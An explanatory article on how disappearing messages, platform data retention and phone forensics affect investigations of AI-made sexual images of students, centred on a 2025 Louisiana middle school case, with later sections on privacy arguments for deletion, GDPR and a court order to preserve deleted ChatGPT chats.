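# Ephemeral messaging, data retention and the investigation of AI-enabled harms

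## What is ephemeral messaging, and why does it matter when the harm was made with AI?

Ephemeral messaging is messaging in which an app deletes content automatically, either once the recipient has viewed it or after a set time. Snapchat is the best-known example, and Signal and WhatsApp have similar features. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, compares this to talking in person or on the phone, which leaves no permanent record of everything people said. It is reasonable to want that, but when the message is itself the harm, as with sexual images made with AI and shared on such apps, the proof may be gone before anyone looks for it. A 2025 case involving such images at a Louisiana middle school shows how deletion affects an investigation and the limits of that effect.

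### The Sixth Ward case

At about 7 a.m. on August 26, 2025, a 13-year-old girl and two friends went to see the guidance counselor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Boys at school had told them that nude pictures of girls there were going around. None of the three had seen one. Based on what the boys said, the girls accused a classmate and two students from other schools of making the pictures and spreading them on Snapchat and possibly TikTok. The 13-year-old had come along for moral support and did not yet know that she was in the pictures too. The fullest account is Hollingsworth and Brook's Associated Press article, *13-year-old girl attacked a boy...* (2025), which draws on a recording of the girl's disciplinary hearing. The platform was also unclear at first. The initial police report concerned a TikTok video with the girls' faces on nude bodies, according to WBRZ's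 *Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office shares update on investigation into AI nude images* (2025).

School administrators and the sheriff's deputy who worked at the school began investigating at once. They interviewed several students and contacted parents, and the deputy searched social media. No student admitted anything, and by the end of the school day investigators had found neither an image nor any evidence that one existed. They put off the rest of the investigation until the next morning, according to the sheriff and the school superintendent in the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (2025).

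The principal, Danielle Coriell, doubted that there was anything to find. When the girl's attorney asked at the hearing why the deputy had not checked the accused boy's phone, Coriell answered, "Kids lie a lot," and added that to her knowledge there were no pictures when she checked again at 2 o'clock.

Fifteen minutes later the girl got on the bus home, where the boy was showing the images to a friend. A photo from the bus supports her account of what was on his phone. Superintendent Jarod Martin later told the school board that the bus video showed at least half a dozen students circulating the images. The girl slapped the boy, hit him again and asked aloud why she was the only one doing this. Two classmates joined in, and then she climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him. A student's video of the fight reached Facebook, where people demanded that the students who had hit him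 be punished.

The sheriff and superintendent wrote that officers responding to that video took statements and obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts. In doing so, they found AI-made nude images of eight girls at the school and two adults. On September 15 detectives charged one boy with ten counts of unlawfully disseminating AI-made images, and in December they charged a second boy with the same offences. In the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office's *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025), the sheriff warns that digital evidence can take weeks or months to get.

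The girl had her disciplinary hearing on the day the first boy was charged. The district had sought to expel her for a full semester, 89 school days, and the panel expelled her. She spent more than ten weeks out of the school before the board let her return on probation on November 7. The sheriff did not charge her. The family's attorney told CBS News, in *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*, that the first boy changed schools without being suspended or expelled. The district says that it followed its protocols, that the public has heard one side of the story, and that federal privacy law stops it from discussing any student's discipline.

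Hollingsworth and Brook link the adults' failure to find the images to Snapchat's deletion, which seems only half right. Outsiders cannot see a private message by searching social media, whether or not the app deletes it. Deletion probably stopped a sympathetic recipient from opening the chat and showing the counselor the picture, though a copy was still on a student's phone that afternoon. The officials' joint statement does not make clear whether the images that detectives eventually found came from a phone or from a company's servers. Nobody can know whether the warrants would have come without the fight.

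### What an investigator has to establish

In a case like this, an investigator has to establish that the image existed, who made it, who sent it, and whether it shows a real person or a real abused child.

Adults at Sixth Ward spent the whole first day trying and failing to prove that the image existed. The girls could only repeat what boys had told them. After talking with the counselor, one girl's father thought it was all "hearsay and rumors".

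Detectives may not have needed to establish who made the images to charge the boys. They charged them under the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 6* (2024), which covers disseminating or selling an AI-made nude of another person with a purpose such as harassment or intimidation. Making the image is not part of the offence. The maximum penalty at the time was six months in prison, a $750 fine, or both. The bill's sponsor believes this was the first prosecution under the law, according to Hollingsworth's *AP report* (2026).

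"Who made it" can also mean more than one person. Somebody chose the photo and ran the tool, a company operated the tool, and somebody trained the model it used. In Pennsylvania, families of 13 students are suing Lancaster Country Day School over roughly 350 sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), their complaint states that two male students pleaded guilty to felony charges in March 2026, yet it still lists the companies behind the image generators as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10". These are allegations, and Bot Mutiny did not confirm the pleas in court records. If the complaint is accurate, the families know who typed the requests but cannot yet say which companies' tools generated the images.

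Showing who sent an image requires connecting an account to a person. The company that carries a message can in principle tell which account sent it, although *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes that some services offer their users anonymity. Children sometimes borrow each other's devices, so the sender may not be the account holder.

When a fake nude shows a known girl, everyone recognises the face, but it is hard to show that the body is not hers. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, told Hollingsworth that victims often feel they have no way of proving the image false because it looks entirely real. The Louisiana statute requires prosecutors to show both that the person is recognisable by "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" and that AI created the image. When a realistic picture shows an unknown child, the problem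 is more urgent, because police need to know whether there is a real child they should be trying to find.

Louisiana has since made some of this easier to prove. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 119* (2026) created an offence of possessing an AI-made nude of a recognisable person under 17, with a sentence of up to five years. The girl's father testified for the bill, as WBRZ's *House panel advances bill to criminalize deepfake images of minors* (2026) reports, and it took effect on August 1, 2026, according to its official history, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB119* (2026). An image on a phone can now support a charge without proof that the phone's owner made or sent it, provided the owner knew or had reason to know that he had no authority to have it. Juvenile law governs the outcome for offenders under 14. The Act exempts people who got such an image without intending or agreeing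 to. It is less clear how the Act treats a student who deliberately photographs someone else's screen to show a teacher.

### How messages disappear

Apps delete messages in several ways, which leave different things behind.

Ephemeral messaging can mean that the company deletes messages from its servers. Snapchat tells users that "delete is our default" and that it designed its servers to delete a Snap, meaning a photo or video message, after all recipients have viewed it. Unopened Snaps are kept somewhat longer. Once the server copy is gone, a warrant to the company cannot produce the Snap. Some services hide a message without deleting it. *Experimental Analysis of Popular Smartphone Apps Offering Anonymity, Ephemerality, and End-to-End Encryption* (2015), a survey of such apps, uses "ephemerality" to mean only that recipients can no longer reach the message through the app, so the server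 may still hold it.

A timer on the device can also delete messages. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, starts the sender's countdown when the message is sent and the recipient's when they read it, so an unread copy can remain on the recipient's device for days after the sender's is deleted. Anyone in the chat can change the timer, but the change affects only new messages.

A view-once photo on Signal does not stay in either person's conversation history. It disappears when the recipient opens it, or within 45 days if nobody does. WhatsApp added a view-once feature in 2021. *ExD* (2023), a paper on how software should explain deletion to its users, cites that feature as a case where it is unclear whether deletion is permanent.

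Deletion is often not permanent. *Ember* (2026), a paper on an experimental messaging system, cites research that found expired content from WhatsApp, Telegram and Snapchat in cache folders, notifications and cloud backups. Recipients can also defeat any disappearing-message feature by copying what they see. Snap tells users that recipients can always take a screenshot, and Signal warns that its timers don't protect against a recipient who photographs the screen with another camera.

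Ephemeral messaging limits how long a message can be read, while end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read it, not the company that carries it. People often confuse the two, but an app can have either without the other. A company might read every message on its servers and delete them all after a day. An encrypted chat with no timer might stay on two phones for ten years, and a detective with one of the phones and its passcode could read it even though the company couldn't.

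A company can still see an encrypted message if the recipient reports it. A technique called message franking lets the service confirm that the sender really sent the reported message, without being able to decrypt it before the report. Automatic deletion shortens the time for reporting a message, as *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* points out, sometimes to seconds or minutes after it is read.

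A message's content is what it says or shows, while its metadata is who sent it, to whom, when, and from which account or address. A company may delete the content at once and keep some metadata for much longer. At a school like Sixth Ward, metadata might show that one boy's account sent a photo to six others at 1:40 p.m., but it would not show that the photo was a fake nude.

### The tools and the harms

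A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Making a realistic fake used to take some skill, but Alexander told Hollingsworth that people can now do it on an app without any technical expertise.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covers nude or sexual pictures of someone, real or AI-made, that another person makes or shares without consent. Victims may be adults, as two were in Lafourche Parish.

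Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, including AI-made material where the law treats it as such. Where the law draws that line can greatly affect a case. Louisiana has a separate crime of unlawful deepfakes, amended in 2026, which covers making or possessing a deepfake of a minor engaged in sexual conduct. It carries five to twenty years in prison, a fine, or both. Under that law, nudity counts as sexual conduct only when the picture exhibits the genitals or the pubic or rectal area to stimulate the viewer sexually, so one fake nude of a girl could meet the definition while another of the same girl does not.

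Sextortion is blackmail with a sexual image. The offender threatens to send it to the victim's friends or family unless the victim pays or supplies more images. Offenders used to need a real sexual image, which they often tricked the victim into sending. Now they can use a nudify tool to make a fake one from a profile photo.

Counts of these harms are rough. According to Hollingsworth, AI-made CSAM images reported to the CyberTipline rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 440,000 in the first half of 2025. The CyberTipline is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. These counts depend on how hard companies look and what they choose to report, so they are a poor measure of how many children are affected. CBS News cites a study by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, in which 1 in 17 children had been victims of deepfake pornography.

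### What changes when there was no camera

When someone leaks a real nude photo, the victim usually knows something useful. She may remember taking it and whom she sent it to, and her phone may still hold the original and the conversation in which she sent it. If someone else took it, that person did so at a particular place and time. An investigator can start from any of these.

A deepfake victim typically has none of them. The girls at Sixth Ward learned about their pictures from gossip. Nothing on their phones could have helped, because they had sent nothing to anyone. A list of people who had private access to the victim doesn't narrow the search much either, since a deepfake can be made from any ordinary photo. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs in the Pennsylvania suit say the two students took their source pictures from yearbooks, school photos, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls.

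So almost all the evidence is held by others, on the devices of whoever made, sent or received the image, on the messaging company's servers, and perhaps in the AI tool's records. A case involving a leaked photo would not have that last source. A nudify service may hold an account name, a payment record and the uploaded photo, but it may also hold nothing, or operate from a country where a Louisiana warrant has no force.

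Deletion also protects the victim less when the image is a fake than when it is a real photo. Deleting every copy of a leaked photo removes it for good, but anyone who still has the photo a fake was made from can make another in a minute. The new fake may look too different from the old one for anyone to recognise it as the same image.

### Retention and preservation

The law can require companies to keep evidence in two ways, which public debate often confuses. Retention means keeping data about all users for a set period, whether or not anyone suspects them. Preservation means not deleting existing data about a named account or report, so that investigators can obtain it later with a warrant or other legal process.

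A retention rule would have required the messaging company to keep some record of what every user it covered sent that week, including every student at Sixth Ward. Preservation would have started with a request about particular accounts. The girls accused three students on the morning of August 26, so an officer who learned those students' usernames could have asked the companies that day to preserve whatever they still had. Neither of the sheriff's two November statements mentions such a request.

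Preservation affects far fewer people than retention, but it cannot recover what a company has already deleted. If the server deleted each Snap once the last recipient had viewed it, a request at 8 in the morning would have preserved the metadata, any Snap that someone had saved or not yet opened, and perhaps little else. Retention could close that gap, but it would mean storing the private messages or records of a great many people whom nobody suspects of anything. Neither covers a copy that exists only on a student's phone. To get that copy, an officer needs the phone and either the owner's consent or legal authority to search it.

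## What does a disappearing AI-made image leave behind?

Suppose a boy saves a photo of a classmate from her Instagram page, runs it through a nudify tool and sends the result on Snapchat to six friends. All six open it, and the app deletes it. By then the picture has passed through the tool's servers, the boy's phone, Snapchat's servers and six more phones. Any of them may still hold a trace, meaning anything left behind that helps to show what happened or who did it. The trace may be a copy of the image, or something as small as a login time.

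### The source photo, the tool and the maker's phone

The source photo usually stays where the boy found it, and the girl can often recognise it. The face, pose and background in the nude may closely match those in the photo, and a close match is good evidence that the nude is fake.

The source photo sometimes also helps show who made the fake. Anyone at the school can copy a yearbook portrait, but a still from a video call must have come from somebody on the call or somebody they shared it with. The plaintiffs in the Lancaster lawsuit say some of the source pictures came from FaceTime calls.

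*Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from two German universities, says that nudify apps and their providers will have traces of the user's queries, the images they uploaded and downloaded, and metadata such as their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. That is plausible, but the paper does not examine any particular service or say how long providers keep the data, which depends on the operator. If the service charges money, a bank or an app store may also have a payment record, which the operator cannot delete.

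The boy's phone probably holds the most evidence. Wyss and colleagues write that a search of a suspect's device might find the finished image, the nudify software, reference photos of the victim, and a saved login for the account that shared the image.

### Snapchat's servers

Under Snap's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since September 21, the company's servers delete Snaps and Chats (text messages) by default within 24 hours of detecting that all recipients have opened them or that they have expired. If a picture goes to six friends, the 24 hours start when the last one opens it. If one of them never does, the server copy may last for weeks. The *Snapchat Guide* from Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, gives a limit of 31 days for unopened Snaps in one-to-one conversations and 7 days in groups. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also gives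 7 or 31 days, depending on the type of message. These periods change, so an officer needs the ones that applied on the day. In December 2021, Snapchat told users that it deleted unopened Snaps after 30 days, or after 24 hours in a group.

The 24-hour window is short but could matter. If it had applied at Sixth Ward, a Snap that the last recipient opened on the evening of August 25 might still have been on the server when the girls went to the counselor at 7 the next morning. It might also have been deleted by then, because 24 hours is the longest that Snap aims to keep an opened message. Snap also warns users that it cannot promise deletion by a specific time.

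Several things can stop Snap from deleting an image. Snap may keep a copy if a court orders it to, if someone reports the content, or if its own systems flag the content or the account for abuse. Users can also save messages in a chat or, since Snap's *Introducing Infinite Retention and Group Streaks*, turn off deletion for a whole conversation, which notifies everyone in it. Some backups also last for what Snap calls a limited period. It is therefore worth asking Snap for a picture even when everyone involved believes it is gone.

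Snap's policy gives no general retention period for reported content. On its EU transparency page, Snap lists a period of 730 days for child sexual exploitation and abuse material that it has detected. That period would not cover a fake nude of an adult, and it would cover a fake nude of a child only if Snap detected the image and classified it as such material.

Metadata is less likely to disappear quickly, though the policy sets no fixed retention period for it either. Snap collects the date and time of posts, who viewed them, access times, IP addresses and device details. According to Snap's *Information for Law Enforcement*, police need legal process to get a user's records, except in emergencies involving a threat of death or serious injury. They can send a formal request for Snap to preserve existing records while they obtain that legal process. A user's consent isn't enough for Snap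 to hand over their data, but users can download their own, so a worried recipient could get a copy of their account records without waiting for police.

If the image appears to show a child and Snap learns of it, Snap sends a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Snap (2026) described what it now puts in these reports when it has the data. The list includes:

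- the IP address from which the user uploaded the content, in certain cases
- the source port, a number that helps to tell apart devices sharing one IP address, which is in more than 90% of reports
- information about the device and, where the device supplies them, its coordinates
- lines of the chat around a reported message
- whether the media came from the user's camera roll or from Snapchat's own camera.

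A picture from an outside nudify tool normally has to enter Snapchat as a saved file, so an investigator would expect to see the camera-roll marker. The marker is weak evidence that an image is AI-made, because every real photo that someone saved first has it too. If the marker shows Snapchat's camera instead, the picture probably didn't come straight from such a tool, although the sender could have photographed another screen.

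In its letter, Snap defends its own record. NCMEC had raised concerns about the company's reports a few weeks earlier, and Snap disputes them. Snap relays that one police task force used to find perhaps one in five of Snap's reports actionable and now finds one in two.

### The recipients' phones

According to Netsafe, the sender gets a notification when a recipient takes a screenshot. An investigator who has only the sender's phone could use that notification to find a recipient who still has the picture.

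The table covers each place the image passes through. Its retention periods for Snapchat are those given above, plus the one for Stories, which are posts that a chosen audience or the public can view. The rules on what legal process police need come from US law.

| Place | What may be there | How long | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl's social media account | Source photo | Until she removes it | The girl, and anyone who can see her page |
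| Nudify service | Uploaded photo, result, queries, IP address, payment details | Depends on the operator | Police, if they know which service it was and can reach its operator |
| Maker's phone | Source photo, nudify tool, finished image, saved logins | Until he deletes them, sometimes longer | Police with his consent or a warrant |
| Snapchat: Snap that everyone has opened | Image | Up to 24 hours by default | Police with a warrant |
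| Snapchat: unopened Snap | Image | 31 days, or 7 days in a group | The recipient, or police with a warrant |
| Snapchat: Story | Image | Usually 24 hours, longer if someone saves it | Its audience, or police with a warrant |
| Snapchat: reported image | Image and perhaps part of the chat | 730 days for child abuse material that Snap detects; no set period in the policy for the rest | Snap's reviewers, NCMEC if it appears to show a child, police with legal process |
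| Snapchat: metadata | Accounts, times, IP addresses, device details | No set period in the policy | Police with legal process, or users for their own accounts |
| Recipients' phones | Screenshots, saved copies, remains in the app's files | Varies with phone and app | The recipients, or police with consent or a warrant |

### What examiners recovered from two phones

The last row of the table is the hardest to establish. Researchers can test it by sending messages whose contents they know and then trying to recover them. *Forensic analysis of ephemeral messaging applications* (Heath, MacDermott and Akinbi, 2023) did this with WhatsApp, Snapchat and Telegram on an iPhone 6s running iOS 12.1 and a Samsung S6 running Android 7. The researchers, including Heath of Merseyside Police's digital forensics unit in England, logged every message, photo and video, disconnected the phones from the network,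 and copied their contents. They mainly used Cellebrite's UFED, a commercial forensic tool, and also used a competing tool, MSAB's XRY, for the main WhatsApp test.

In that test, two phones exchanged 12 items under a seven-day timer, so there were 24 items to look for across both phones. Before the timer ran out, Cellebrite recovered 18 of them in full and XRY recovered 12. After it ran out, Cellebrite recovered 10 and XRY recovered none.

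All ten were on the iPhone. Cellebrite fully recovered every item there except a view-once photo and a view-once video that the phone had received, and both left blurred thumbnails. On the Samsung, every text and photo was gone, and only blank entries showed where the videos had been. An examiner using XRY would have found nothing useful on the same iPhone from which Cellebrite recovered nearly everything, so a report that nothing was found on a phone can reflect the limits of the software.

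WhatsApp stored each message's expiry time in a database on the phone and checked it against the phone's clock, so the timer worked without a connection. The iPhone may have kept messages that should have disappeared because the app had not run since they expired. In a second test, the researchers restarted the app after the expiry time had passed, and the iPhone then kept only a single blank entry from the messages with a timer. The Samsung kept more than the iPhone this time. Cellebrite recovered the text of its expired messages, but not the photos or videos, from a temporary file in which the database had recorded recent changes.

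In a third test the researchers set both phones' clocks back by two days and recovered everything. According to their log, they did this about two hours after sending the messages, well within the 24-hour timer, so the test shows that setting the clocks back can delay deletion, but not that it can restore expired messages. Changing the clocks also alters the phones, and British police guidance tells officers not to change data that a court may later rely on.

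Other places gave up less:

- Cloud backups of WhatsApp yielded little more than dates before the messages expired, with some texts and media from the Samsung, and no messages afterwards.
- On a computer linked to WhatsApp, the researchers found three photos in working memory while the app was open, including a view-once photo. The photos were no longer there after the messages expired.
- The computer's disk still had a record of which phone had connected to it.

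The Snapchat result is closest to the imagined case. Cellebrite recovered 11 of 14 items from the Samsung, whether or not anyone had saved them, and none from the iPhone. Heath and colleagues think an iPhone would need a deeper kind of extraction than the one they used.

Two of the three items missing from the Samsung were photos with a ten-second limit, the kind of Snap a boy might well choose for a fake nude. A record of each message survived, but the picture did not. The third was a photo that the recipient had replayed and saved. According to the log, the researchers took both phones offline and switched them off ten minutes after the first message, so some of the recovered texts may not have been due for deletion yet. A 2017 experiment by Alyahya and Kausar, which Heath and colleagues cite, also recovered many Snapchat texts from an Android phone but no deleted Snaps.

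Telegram's secret chats were hard to recover from either phone. Cellebrite got no Telegram chats from the iPhone, not even ordinary ones. On the Samsung, it displayed the secret chat with a date in 2015, seven years too early. Reading the raw database by hand, the researchers corrected the dates and found pieces of text and the file location of a sent photo. They used that location to find the original image, which was still on the sender's phone after the chat had expired. This seems to be the most useful result for an AI-made image.

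These recovery rates should not be applied to a phone seized today, because the apps date from late 2021 and early 2022 and the phones' operating systems were old even then. Heath and colleagues add that neither Cellebrite nor XRY officially supported recovering disappearing messages at the time of the tests, and that both have since gained support. Apps and phones have also changed, sometimes in ways that make recovery harder.

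### Signal messages in the notification store

A phone can copy a message somewhere the messaging app does not control. In July 2025, a group attacked an immigration detention center in Alvarado, Texas, and one of them shot a police officer. At a 2026 trial over the attack, an FBI witness described getting Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone even though Signal was no longer on it. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reports, based on accounts from people who heard the testimony, that the iPhone had saved the contents of incoming messages in its notification database.

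The agents got the messages from notifications the phone had displayed, without breaking Signal's encryption. They recovered only incoming messages, because a phone doesn't notify its owner of messages the owner sends. The method might be even less useful for images, since a notification about a photo may contain little more than the sender's name and the time. That would at least show that something arrived from that person.

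Apple then released an iPhone update. According to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*, iPhones with the update should no longer save copies of deleted messages from Signal or any other app, and the update also purges copies already saved. Two identical phones with the same message history could now give an examiner different evidence if only one has the update.

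Apple's fix was reasonable, because people who delete a message expect it to be gone, and most of them are not suspects. But a method that worked at a trial in the spring may fail by the autumn, so anyone citing research on what a phone retains has to say which software version it covered.

### Does AI make the offender harder to find?

Wyss and colleagues argue that AI helps an abuser stay unknown but can leave more evidence against one whom police have already identified. They distinguish the investigative use of traces, which is to find suspects or reduce their number, from the evaluative use, which is to weigh competing explanations once there is a suspect, such as whether he made the image or merely received it.

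The evaluative use comes down to a ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of these traces if he made the image ÷ probability of these traces if he did not.

Searching a phone only for the image is not enough to tell whether its owner made or received it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 90% of makers and 60% of recipients would still have the picture on their phones. Finding it would multiply the odds that the owner is the maker by only 1.5. If 80% of makers but only 5% of recipients would have the nudify tool installed, finding the tool would multiply those odds by 16. Finding a camera doesn't similarly help identify who took a real photo, because almost every phone has one.

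Wyss and colleagues test the argument on four imagined scenarios, each before and after generative AI.

Mallory secretly films sex with Alice and uploads the video after they break up. The video shows the flat they shared and Mallory's tattoos, and the file has metadata from the recording. If Mallory instead generates the video from ordinary photos, none of this evidence exists, and investigators are left with the account, the time of the upload and whatever is on Mallory's phone.

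This assessment seems right about the picture but too pessimistic about the account. Wyss and colleagues treat login addresses as little more than a clue to the offender's time zone, but police told Snap that source ports had become critical to locating offenders, which suggests that connection data can lead investigators much closer to them. Anyone investigating would also still ask first about a vindictive former partner.

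The argument is strongest for sextortion. To get a real picture from a victim, an offender often had to talk to them on a dating site and then move to a messaging app. The offender could make a mistake in any of these conversations, and police could compare the different registration details each company held. With a fake image, the offender can skip these conversations and begin with the threat. The offender still demands payment, so police can still try to trace the money.

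A voyeur who photographs people secretly has to be near them or hide a camera, which can leave fingerprints or security footage. Someone who downloads a holiday photo and uses AI to undress the person in it leaves neither, but the tool's records may contain their queries and images, and the tool itself may be on their phone. However, police normally learn which service to ask only after they have a suspect. They could also start with the records of a service they have seized and look for its users, though Wyss and colleagues do not consider this approach.

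**Cyberflashing** is sending sexual pictures to people who didn't ask for them, often from a fake account. AI makes little difference, as Wyss and colleagues acknowledge, because the traces that identify the sender come from sending the picture. But police can link cases when a man sends the same picture of himself to several women, and they may lose that link if he generates a new one each time.

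The cyberflashing case points to a limit on the whole argument. Removing clues from the picture matters most when the picture was the best clue, and in a school it often isn't. The girls at Sixth Ward named a suspect before any adult had seen an image. None of the four scenarios involves classmates. In a case like theirs, the pool of suspects is small and the adults lack proof, which the new traces on a suspect's phone would help provide. Those traces are of little use against an anonymous blackmailer on another continent, because nobody knows whose phone to search.

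Wyss and colleagues conclude that generative AI benefits abusers overall. They reason from examples and do not count cases, so it is unknown how often police fail to identify the maker of a fake compared with the sharer of a real photo.

### Live calls with a fake voice or face

An image exists as a file at least briefly, but a live call may never produce one. Software can change a caller's voice or face while they talk, and the other person hears or sees only the result. Unless somebody records the call, an examiner has no fake audio or video to analyze. Snap tells its users that voice and video chats between friends on Snapchat delete by default.

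The phone company or app will often have a record of the call, including the accounts or numbers, the time and the length. This is valuable if the caller denies having rung, but it doesn't show whether the voice was real. A mother who sent money because her "son" rang in tears needs to show that the caller wasn't him, and his phone records and whereabouts may do that better than anything on her phone.

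A transcript has the same weakness. Snapchat can transcribe voice messages, and a transcript could preserve a threat or a demand for money, but it would not preserve the fake voice.

The caller may still have some evidence. Cloning a voice requires a sample of it, so the caller's computer may contain a recording of the son. The caller may also have the cloning software or an account with a company that sells it. If the caller prepared sentences in advance and played them over the phone, those audio files may survive too. As with images, police have to find the caller before they can look for this evidence.

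In sextortion by video call, the offender may well be the one with a recording. A blackmailer who uses a fake face to persuade someone to undress on camera needs footage to threaten them with. That footage shows a real person, so it is intimate imagery in the ordinary sense, even though the offender's face was fake. Depending on how the offender recorded the call, it may also be the only surviving copy of the fake face.

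## What does deletion protect, and what happens when it is suspended?

Most of what disappears on Snapchat has no value as evidence. Roesner, Gill and Kohno surveyed 127 adult users for *Sex, Lies, or Kittens?* (2014) and found that most used the app because it was fun and few used it mainly for sexual pictures. In *Sharing the small moments* (2016), Bayer, Ellison and colleagues found that college students enjoyed Snapchat more than other ways of keeping in touch and mostly used it to share everyday moments with people they trusted. Both studies are old and neither covered schoolchildren, so they are only indirect evidence about why a 13-year-old likes the app. They do count against the idea that people choose disappearing messages because they have something to hide.

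### The case for deletion

Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), published a defence of disappearing messages in January 2025. He admits that no app can guarantee deletion, but sees the timer as a way to carry out an agreement. Two friends could agree to delete their conversations by hand, but the subject is awkward to raise, and people forget to delete conversations that no longer matter. The app deletes the messages for them. In Pluralistic's *When Automation Becomes Enforcement* (2022), Cory Doctorow describes reaching the same view. He had thought disappearing messages were a foolish way to send secrets to people you distrust, then decided that they were for people who trust each other.

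Gillmor also argues that in the past a posted letter usually existed in one copy and a conversation left no record, while phones now keep years of both kinds of exchange. Anyone who gets into the phone, including a thief, a spy or an abusive partner, can read these messages unless they have truly been deleted.

Deletion can also protect people from governments. In the text of a keynote speech, Signal gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who received a two-year prison sentence after helping her daughter get an abortion. Meta gave police the pair's Facebook messages, which became key evidence. It could not have done so if it had already deleted them. Signal links the case to the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* ruling, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, but the abortion came before the ruling and broke an older Nebraska ban.

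In a letter to technology companies, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described more recent demands (EFF, 2026). In September 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security sent Meta a subpoena to identify people who had documented immigration raids in California. The department dropped this demand and a similar one in Pennsylvania after the users challenged them. In October it asked Google about a retiree who had criticised its policies, and federal agents later came to the retiree's door.

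A message timer would not have protected the people in California, because the government wanted their identities. Only a company that kept fewer account records could have protected them, but a detective needs those same records to connect a fake nude to the person who sent it.

Deletion has drawbacks even where nobody is abused. Boing Boing's *What ephemeral messaging is good for* (2019) mentions public officials who use self-deleting apps to avoid their duty to keep records, and historians who will have few private messages to read.

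### The person in the picture

Gillmor's strongest concession is that deletion can help abusers. If it worked perfectly, someone could send you a threat knowing that you could never show it to anyone who might help. He thinks a recipient who secretly keeps a copy of such a message is in the right.

This helps less with deepfakes, because the victim is usually not the recipient. The boy who sends a fake nude and the friends who open it may all be happy for it to disappear, so the depicted girl's best hope is that a recipient breaks the agreement on her behalf.

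A victim of image abuse wants every copy of the image deleted, but she needs one kept as evidence until somebody believes her. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US group that supports these victims, advises people to save evidence before they ask a website to remove an image, but a victim can do that only if she can see the image.

### Data minimisation and storage limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit the personal data they keep. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows the company to keep data that identify people only for as long as that purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, but a photo-editing service that needs a user's photo for ten seconds could not justify keeping it for ten years in case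 the police ask for it.

Neither principle forbids keeping evidence. People can ask a company to erase their data, but it may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if someone needs the data for a legal claim. National laws can therefore require retention, although European courts have struck down some of the broadest of these laws.

A less familiar right, in Article 18, fits the deepfake victim better. People can ask a company to keep data about them that it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. The company can then store the data but do little else with it. A fake nude of a recognisable girl is almost certainly personal data about her, so she could ask a service to store the image instead of destroying it. She would have to know which service had the image and ask before it was deleted.

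### When the stored images leak

Services that make sexual images hold material that can do great harm if it leaks. In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding a database with no password or encryption that appeared to belong to GenNomis, a South Korean AI image generator. It held 93,485 images and text files, about 48 gigabytes. Many of the images were explicit. Some seemed to show children, and others showed celebrities altered to look like children. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that Fowler had found another image-generation company's database left open. It held more than a million images and videos, including photos of real people altered to make them appear nude.

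An open database shows how carelessly some of these companies store files, though it does not prove that anyone else copied them. The people in the pictures had no account to close and probably did not know the service existed.

The prompts and pictures in both databases were also the kind of evidence a detective would hope to get from a nudify service. A law requiring such services to keep everything for a year would help investigators, but it would also create more databases like these. The operators most likely to leave a database exposed are probably the least likely to comply with a warrant.

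### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

For several months in 2025, a US court barred OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from deleting its users' data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations later brought similar suits. The plaintiffs argued that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced their articles, which made users' conversations evidence.

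OpenAI normally purges a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. In January 2025 the news organisations asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, to make the company keep deleted chats. She refused to order wholesale preservation, but raised the case of a hypothetical user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. She asked whether the company could set such chats aside or anonymise them.

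By May, Wang still had no clear answer. Her *Order* of May 13 (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, in a second *Order* (2025), Wang refused to reconsider and left open whether the deleted chats were relevant enough to justify the burden of preserving them.

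According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order suspended deletion for people using the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and for developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API). It did not affect large customers using the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores.

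OpenAI (2025) argued in its formal objection that people trust ChatGPT with household finances, family illness and private fears, and that the order made it break its promises to them. It also argued that compliance would take months of engineering work, and that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the billions of chats it had kept.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

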